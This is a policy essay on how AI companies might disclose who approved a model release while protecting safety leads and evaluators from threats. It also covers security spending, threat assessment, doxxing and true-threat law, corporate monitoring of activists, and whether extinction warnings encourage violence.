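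Evaluators at an AI company prepare their written reports in advance, and expecting eventual publication should make them more careful. A junior evaluator who tells a vice-president that a test looks wrong is speaking spontaneously, and the prospect of a transcript might discourage that conversation. The company should publish the written reports and record who was present and what they decided, but it should not promise to publish every word spoken.

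Hetzel, a former official of the Federal Reserve's Richmond branch, wants the Fed to publish transcripts and staff analysis sooner (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*). The new chair, Kevin Warsh, has cut the post-meeting statement from 341 words to 132 (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). His reason was that markets had come to depend too much on the bank's guidance. An AI company that explains its releases voluntarily can shorten its explanations just as easily, so a rule has to set their minimum content.

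The transcripts were delayed to protect frank discussion and keep markets calm. Nobody has measured whether a years-long delay also reduces threats. It probably does, since most people's anger fades, though not everyone's.

### A release approved by five votes to two

Suppose a frontier developer's seven directors, including the chief executive, vote five to two to release a new model. The chief executive votes with the majority. The safety lead, who is not a director, has objected in writing. Six evaluators ran the tests, and an outside firm audited the tests under a lead assessor. The company has never published the safety lead's name. The country has an AI regulator that can question any of these people and fine the company. The table shows one way to combine the designs.

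| Person | Public now | Regulator now | Public later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Name, vote and signed reasons for the release | The same, with all the papers the board saw | Nothing left to add |
| Six other directors | Names, the tally, and the minority's reasons without signatures | Each director's vote and interests | Each vote, before shareholders next elect directors |
| Safety lead | The post, its powers and a summary of the objection | Name, full memo and a private interview | Name after two years, or sooner if the lead wishes |
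| Six evaluators | Their number, the list of tests and the results | Names, who ran which test, conflicts of interest | No names without consent |
| Outside auditor | The firm, its fee, its ties to the company and its findings | The lead assessor's name and interests | The lead assessor's name after one year |

The public can judge the decision on the day it is announced, because it has the arguments on both sides and a named chief executive to question. The directors' votes can stay private until shareholders are about to use them. The regulator needs everything immediately, since it may have to interview somebody the next morning.

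The figures in the next table are all invented, to illustrate why the rows differ. Added exposure is for one person, in percentage points a year. The accountability gain, also in percentage points, is the rise in the chance that someone with power over that person will question them if the decision was badly made, compared with only the regulator having the name.

| Person | Exposure if named now | Gain if named now | Exposure if named later | Gain if named later |
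|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.1 | 20 | – | – |
| Each other director, with vote | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Safety lead | 3.0 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Each evaluator | 2.0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Lead assessor | 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The safety lead, whom both sides could blame, has the highest exposure. Naming all 15 people at once would add 0.1 + 3 + 3 + 12 + 1 = 19.1 points of risk, 12 of them from the evaluators. The scheme adds 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.1 points. If we add up the gains the same way, the scheme keeps 78.5 of the 92 points of accountability, or 85%, for about a ninth of the exposure.

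The result depends on the invented figures and on how much exposure a society will accept for accountability. Let k be the points of accountability it requires to accept one point of exposure. Delaying the directors' votes loses 1 point of accountability and saves 0.3 of exposure, so it is worthwhile only if k is above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. Naming the safety lead after two years adds 3 points of accountability and 0.6 of exposure, so it is worthwhile only if k is below 5. The scheme in the first table is therefore best only for k between 3.3 and 5. A society that cared more about accountability would have a lower k and publish the votes immediately, while one that cared more about safety would have a higher k and never name the lead. On these figures, the evaluators would stay unnamed unless k fell below about 1.7.

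If the lead's name is already public, as Saachi Jain's is at OpenAI, the company cannot protect the lead by withholding it. The company can still let the lead decide whether the summary should identify the role the objection came from.

### Leaks, capture and blame

The regulator's file could leak. In 1961 the Federal Reserve gave a congressional committee its minutes for 1960 on condition that they stayed private. The committee passed them to two experts, and parts of the 74-page digest they wrote reached the newspapers. When the congressman who had requested those minutes asked for more in 1964, the Federal Reserve refused, citing what had happened to the earlier ones. A leak can harm the people named, and it can also cause the regulator to lose access to future records.

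The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can open the file. Suppose each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^80 ≈ 33% with 40 people and 1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 5% with five. The regulator can also replace names with numbers in the main file and keep the key elsewhere, as the Federal Reserve does with its forecasts. That works for six evaluators but not for a safety lead, whose job title identifies them. The file should contain no home addresses, since the regulator can reach everyone through the company.

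A regulator that serves the companies it is meant to oversee could hold every name and never ask a question. The law should therefore fix the dates on which votes and names become public, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the regulator's cooperation. It should also require a public index of what remains sealed, because outsiders can't demand a record they don't know exists, as the 17 years of hidden transcripts showed. The entry for this release might list "six directors' votes, one objection, six evaluators' names", with any dates for unsealing them. Outsiders who know a record exists can sue for it. In 1975 David Merrill, a law student, sued the Federal Reserve for records of two recent meetings, and two courts ruled in his favour.

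A second body, such as a national audit office, could keep a duplicate file in case the regulator loses or alters its own. But if five more people can open the duplicate, the chance of a leak over two years rises from 5% to nearly 10%. That added risk is probably worth taking for the votes and the safety lead's memo, though not for the evaluators' names, which are the most dangerous to leak and the least useful to an outsider.

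A company might also try to avoid scrutiny by claiming that threats against its staff prevent it from saying anything about how it approved the model. Under the scheme this would let it withhold very little, because an exemption covers a name and never the post, the tally, the reasons or the test results. Companies House lets a company apply on behalf of its directors and owners. For AI companies it would be better to let only the person at risk apply, so that a company cannot hide people who would be happy to speak. The regulator could also publish how many applications came from each company's staff and how many it granted. Forty applications in the week after an accident would be a reason to look more closely, although the threats might be real.

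The safety lead is the easiest person to blame. If the chief executive claims after an accident that "safety signed off", reporters can see from the published summary of the lead's objection that this is false. If the company had published nothing, the lead would have had to choose between staying silent and breaking a confidentiality agreement. The regulator's dated copy of the memo also prevents anyone from rewriting it after the accident.

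The company could harm the lead more subtly by giving their name to a friendly journalist or dismissing them for a supposedly unrelated reason. A rule could treat deliberately naming a protected person as retaliation. It could also require the company to tell the regulator within a few days when the lead leaves, so that an official can interview the lead privately. The lead needs the right to publish their own name and the memo, minus any details that would help an attacker misuse the model. Otherwise the company could use the secrecy meant to protect the lead to silence them.

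### Who decides on exemptions

The company should not decide whether a name stays secret, because it benefits from secrecy. The officials who supervise the company are also a poor choice, since they deal with its staff every week and may want to keep them cooperative. A separate officer in the regulator could take the first decision, with advice from police who assess threats. Companies House has dropped a similar step. The applicant, or a journalist who objects to the secrecy, could then appeal to a judge, who can hear the journalist's arguments without revealing the name.

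The evidence a person needs to stay unnamed should depend on how much the public would lose by not knowing the name. Evaluators should need none, because the public gains so little from naming them. A safety lead or lead assessor who wants to stay unnamed after the normal date should need concrete evidence of danger, such as a message sent to them, an attack on somebody in a similar post, or a campaign against the company that singles out its staff. Sweden requires about this much evidence. Chief executives should not be able to get an exemption from being named, and directors should be able to keep their votes secret only in an emergency and only until shareholders next vote. If they are in serious danger they need protection, but the people who elected them still need to know what they did.

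An exemption should last for one year and end unless the person renews it with recent evidence. A threat from someone now in prison might not justify a second year, but a new threat would. Companies House gives 42 days' notice before publication, which is a good idea because it gives the person time to appeal, warn relatives or move house. An exemption should end early if its holder lied to get it, or if an inquiry finds that the holder committed serious misconduct and the public needs to know who it was.

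Publication cannot be undone, so the name should stay secret while an application or an appeal is pending. The officer should have to decide within 30 days, so that people don't apply merely to gain time. If the officer misses that deadline, the application should go straight to the judge. Otherwise a captured regulator could keep a name secret for years by doing nothing.

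## Protecting people whose names are public

Chief executives who approve AI releases, company directors, and councillors who vote on data centres have to stay named, however serious the threats against them. Since an attacker can always learn who they are, protecting them means making them harder to find, spotting dangerous people early, or stopping an attacker at the door.

### Guards and secure homes

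On 15 April 2026 a man entered Anthropic's San Francisco lobby by closely following an employee who had swiped a badge. He carried an envelope marked with the name of an executive who, he said, was "going to be killed". Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that a guard rushed to stop him and that nobody was hurt or arrested.

Listed American companies have to disclose what they spend on guarding their highest-paid executives at home, because securities regulators treat it as a personal benefit. *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* (Dunham, 2026) cites figures from Equilar, a firm that analyses executive pay. The share of S&P 500 companies paying for such security rose from 23.5% in 2021 to 39.7% in 2025, and the median amount rose from about $44,000 to $136,000. Meta spent $22 million in 2025 protecting Mark Zuckerberg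 and his family, about 160 times the 2025 median and more than Google, Apple, Amazon and Netflix combined. Nvidia's spending rose from $690,000 in 2023 to $3.5 million in 2025.

Those figures predate the attack on Sam Altman's home. Equilar's research director traced the increase mainly to the December 2024 murder of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. According to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are also spending millions, and companies now protect other managers known for their central role in developing AI.

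A company that pays for an alarm at an evaluator's house does not have to report it separately, so the published figures show little about security for junior staff. Guarding these employees as closely as chief executives are guarded would be expensive. At $22 an hour, the wage that a union leader quoted for San Francisco's guards, keeping one guard on duty around the clock costs 24 × 365 × $22 = $192,720 a year in wages alone. Guarding six evaluators this way would cost over $1.1 million. If a home inspection, an alarm and help with removing personal data cost $10,000 per household (an invented figure), the same money would cover 115 households.

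The guards are also the first people an attacker meets. Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay in September 2026, and that Anthropic told its employees it was best to work from home. Most of those employees presumably had no guards at home.

### Spotting dangerous people early

Threat assessment teams try to identify potential attackers before guards have to deal with them. They collect worrying messages and sightings, open a file on the person responsible, and judge whether that person is moving from a grievance towards an attack. Anthropic's 2025 job advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Specialist* describes this work. The specialist would watch social media and the dark web, investigate "persons of interest" and assess the security of homes. Anthropic wanted experience with WAVR-21, a 21-item guide for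 assessing factors such as motive, access to weapons and signs of planning.

Teams keep files on people because threatening messages are a poor guide to who will attack. *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999) studied 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans, or come close to it, since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. A company that investigated only threatening emails would miss most attackers and spend most of its time on people who would never attack.

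Liferaft, which monitors the web for corporate clients, counted a sevenfold rise in threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May 2026, according to Il Post. But Liferaft sells protection against these threats, and a count of posts doesn't show how many of the writers were dangerous. Anthropic's record is somewhat more encouraging. The Wall Street Journal found that several people involved in incidents the company reported to police were already on its watch list, though the list's usefulness depends on how many harmless people were also on it.

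### Home addresses and data brokers

The federal Anderl Act helps judges take their addresses offline but does not cover AI staff. California's Delete Act covers all the state's residents, who since January 2026 have been able to send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website. Since August, brokers have had to process requests at least every 45 days, but they may keep information that comes from public records. Staff in other states cannot use the system.

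Paid removal services are a weak substitute. Consumer Reports (2024), in *Data Defense*, signed up 28 volunteers for these services and checked 13 people-search websites. The volunteers had 332 listings at the start, about 12 per person, and the services had removed 35% of them after four months. Among volunteers whose details were removed by hand, 70% of listings came down.

Removing a third of the online copies of a home address reduces an attacker's chance of finding it by much less than a third, because the attacker needs only one. Suppose a searcher has an independent 20% chance of finding each copy. With 12 copies online, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%. With eight left, it is 83%, and it falls to 20% only when one copy remains. Because nearly every copy has to be removed, someone has to check again every few months, which an employer can do more easily than a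 frightened employee. Removing copies doesn't help if the attacker already knows where the person lives or goes to the office instead.

### Who is left out

Threats also reach families. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and then allegedly posted a threat to skin employees' children. A company can offer relatives the same data removal it offers staff, pay for a hotel while police investigate, and tell a child's school whom to watch for. But employees have to report the threat first, and during the pandemic nearly half of the scientists harassed on their own social media accounts did not tell their employers.

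California law requires companies to do some of this. Since July 2024 most employers there have had to keep a written plan for preventing workplace violence and a log of violent incidents, including threats, that leaves out names. Those logs could supply part of the data on threats that regulators lack. But the law exempts people who work remotely from a place of their own choosing, so it does not cover threats they receive while working at home. An employer can also ask a court for a restraining order on an employee's behalf. Since 2025 the employer has had to let the employee decline to be named in the order. Otherwise the sender would learn from the court papers that the threat had reached its target.

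People outside the company have less protection, even when its decisions put them at risk. Anthropic's trustees are not its employees. Outside evaluators depend on small research groups, academics depend on universities that may never have handled a death threat, and councillors depend on police forces with many other calls. Anthropic's 2025 advertisement refers to threats against "executives and other personnel", which may or may not include any of these people.

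If a developer pays for its outside evaluators' security, it could remove that protection by ending the contract after an unwelcome report. It would be better for all the large developers to pay into a fund run by an independent body. The fund could cover evaluators, trustees and academic advisers for a year or two after their work ends, since anger about a model may come long after the tests.

### When a threat is a crime

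Prosecution can lock up a dangerous person and may deter others, but it usually begins after the harm. To convict someone for making a threat, American prosecutors also have to show that it was a "true threat", a serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The First Amendment protects exaggeration and abusive language. At a 1966 rally against the Vietnam War, Robert Watts said that if the army made him carry a rifle, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J.", meaning President Lyndon Johnson. The crowd laughed, and in 1969 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction, calling the remark political hyperbole.

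For decades, courts disagreed about whether convicting someone for a threat required proof of the speaker's state of mind. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a singer he had never met, creating new accounts whenever she blocked him. One message told her to die. She cancelled performances and stopped walking alone. Colorado convicted him of stalking by showing that a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening. The Court ruled, seven to two, that the state also had to prove recklessness, meaning that he was aware others could regard his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

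An angry customer who emails an evaluator that "your family won't be safe if you release this" can therefore be guilty without intending to hurt anyone. However frightened the evaluator is, a person who does not understand how the words will sound is not guilty. Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned in dissent that delusional speakers could escape on this ground. This matters to AI companies, given what the defence says about the man accused of attacking Altman's home. The ruling applies to threats and does not protect people who carry out physical attacks such as firebombings. Craig Missakian, the federal prosecutor in the Altman case, told reporters that the authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism, according to Fortune (2026). Federal law has no general crime of domestic terrorism, so the label may affect the investigation and sentence more than the charges.

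The Court has not decided whether a statement made only to a chatbot can be a punishable threat. In 2025 Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had written to its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, "in his sights". The words are close to Watts's, but Watts spoke at a rally, where the crowd laughed, while this user wrote only to a chatbot. The user later told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Police did not arrest him, and Anthropic had not shown them the messages, citing its own policy.

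In October 2026 the company's report of another chat did lead to an arrest. Constantin (2026) describes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* how deputies went to the home of a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*. To convict her of making a true threat, prosecutors would have to show that she knew a person might read the chat and take it seriously.

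### Publishing an address

Anti-doxxing laws can apply before anyone makes a threat, because they punish people for publishing information that would help an attacker find a victim. Federal law makes it a crime to publish the home address of a federal officer, juror or witness with intent to threaten them or incite violence. It does not cover AI staff or most councillors. A California law protects everyone, but prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant both to frighten the victim and to get others to harass or injure them. That requirement protects most journalists and protesters from prosecution, but it also protects people who carelessly post an address during a public row.

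Protesters have long published names to apply pressure. During a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi in the 1960s, activists read out the names of black customers who broke it, and some of those customers suffered violence. The Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the activists' speech was still protected even though it might embarrass or coerce people. By the same reasoning, a group may publish a list of the directors who voted to release a model and ask people to shame them.

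Opponents of abortion went further in the 1990s. After several doctors named on earlier posters had been killed, they issued more "wanted"-style posters of doctors, and a related website struck through the names of doctors whom gunmen had killed. In 2002 a federal appeals court held by six votes to five that the posters and the website's list were true threats, although neither contained an explicit threat. A similar list of AI executives with a line through one name could also be a true threat if prosecutors showed that whoever published it acted recklessly.

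Laws against publishing home addresses are more likely to fail in court if they ignore the publisher's intent. In 2016 a California blogger protested against gun control by posting the home addresses of 40 legislators who had voted for it. A state law let officials who feared for their safety demand the removal of their addresses, and his web host took the post down. A federal judge then stopped the state from enforcing the law against him, because it probably violated the First Amendment. The addresses had no bearing on the merits of the votes, but the judge gave weight to their use in a political protest. AI companies that want similar powers for their staff should expect the same challenge, and would do better to ask for limits on brokers who sell addresses in bulk.

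### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

Security teams can also infringe on the rights of people who threaten nobody. Boguslaw reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to follow activists who oppose the rapid development of AI, and described its approach as "pre-crime".

Job advertisements confirm one part of this, that Anthropic planned to track activism as a type of threat. In June the company advertised for someone to lead a programme on risks to the whole organisation. The advertisement, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, lists activism among the threats to "identify, assess, and track", alongside terrorism, crime and insider risk. An August advertisement for a more junior specialist, which Boguslaw quotes, adds investigating threats and gathering openly available information on "specific threats,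 actors, and events". The June advertisement does not define activism or mention a register of activists or predicting crimes.

"Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term. Anthropic's closest statement to it came in a podcast with James Neufeld, whose company Samdesk sells Anthropic alerts about breaking events. An Anthropic security manager said the goal was to move from reacting to threats to "predictive and preventative" work. A colleague, Keon Ellison, said Samdesk had given an hour's warning that a planned protest was starting early, so the team could take an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. The organisers had moved the time because of a permit, so the protest was apparently lawful. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* went further than the evidence by attributing the pre-crime approach to the advertised job.

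Anthropic did not answer the Prospect's questions. It had told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. That describes ordinary threat assessment, in which a company watches individuals who have done something worrying, but it does not explain why activism was on the list.

Critics fear that peaceful opponents will end up in the same files as dangerous people. Boguslaw suggests that if the government designates AI critical infrastructure, federal agencies could come to see protesters as extremists. He also contrasts the monitoring with Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. The technology writer Brian Merchant mocked a company that needs live surveillance to help its executives avoid the public.

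Merchant's objection is the weakest. A company can steer an executive around a crowd without silencing the protesters or collecting their names. Recording who attended would be different, because people who expect to be in a company's files may stay home, much as threatened Swedish politicians stay silent. The June advertisement also puts activism and insider risk in the same job. An employee who signs an open letter and then talks to a protest group could fall under both headings, and the advertisement doesn't distinguish dissent from disloyalty.

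Companies can err by reporting too few people to the police or too many. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the San Francisco Standard that companies face serious liability if they stay silent and a crime follows, and that as the public comes to hate them more, they will be pressed to report people who should not be targets. OpenAI faced the first risk when its staff debated whether to alert police to a ChatGPT user. Leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Mother Jones (2026).

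Goldman's second point follows from how rare attackers are. Suppose a million users write something violent to a chatbot in a year, and ten of them are dangerous. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,009 people, fewer than 1% of them dangerous. Human reviewers have to find the nine among them, and the police can't check the reviewers' judgement without seeing the messages.

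Anthropic could meet most of these objections without weakening its security. It could limit its files to people who have threatened, stalked or tried to reach someone, never opening one for an opinion or for attending a protest, and delete each file after a fixed period without new incidents. It could give police the relevant messages whenever it reports a user. An outside reviewer could check a sample of files, and the company could publish how many files it holds and how many of its reports to police led to charges.

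### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Some people want to reduce the number of potential attackers by changing how the industry talks about AI. Three days after the attack on Altman's home, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, urged the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the conversation was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He criticised both "doomers" and people who promise a life of leisure by the beach.

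The best evidence for this view is the accused man's own document, which referred to "our impending extinction", according to the complaint quoted by Fortune (2026). Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone could see violence against its leaders as self-defence, and some of those leaders have themselves warned of catastrophe. Il Post suggested that executives' predictions of upheaval, some of them apocalyptic, had helped create fear and resentment. After the attack, industry leaders disagreed about how to describe their products, according to Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026).

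In the summer of 2026, Amodei replied to this kind of criticism. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause, calling the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies and governments. Other evidence supports him. Polls find that Americans' pessimism about AI comes mostly from more immediate worries, such as jobs and relationships. The note at Ron Gibson's door in Indianapolis was about data centres, and the threats against WiseTech's chief executive followed job cuts. Even the accused man may have had a different inspiration. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had called online for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering Brian Thompson.

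We cannot tell from one defendant's writings what would have happened without the warnings, particularly if he was psychotic. Experiments help a little. In *Fueling the Fire*, Kalmoe (2014) showed people political messages with or without mildly violent metaphors such as fighting. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but not across the whole sample. The study measured only attitudes and did not test predictions of disaster. It suggests that speakers should avoid the language of war and punishment, especially about named individuals, but gives no reason to avoid stating a risk.

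Each side also has something to gain. OpenAI would benefit from calmer talk before it sells shares, while critics suspect that companies warn of catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that people inside AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so a norm against alarming statements would silence the people best placed to notice a danger. American law gives such a norm little support, since courts let the state punish advocacy only when the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it. In the imagined company, the safety lead's memo might have warned of mass deaths. If the chief executive could dismiss the memo as incendiary, the safety lead would be no safer, because they would be the person most likely to be blamed and would have lost the means of explaining what they had advised.
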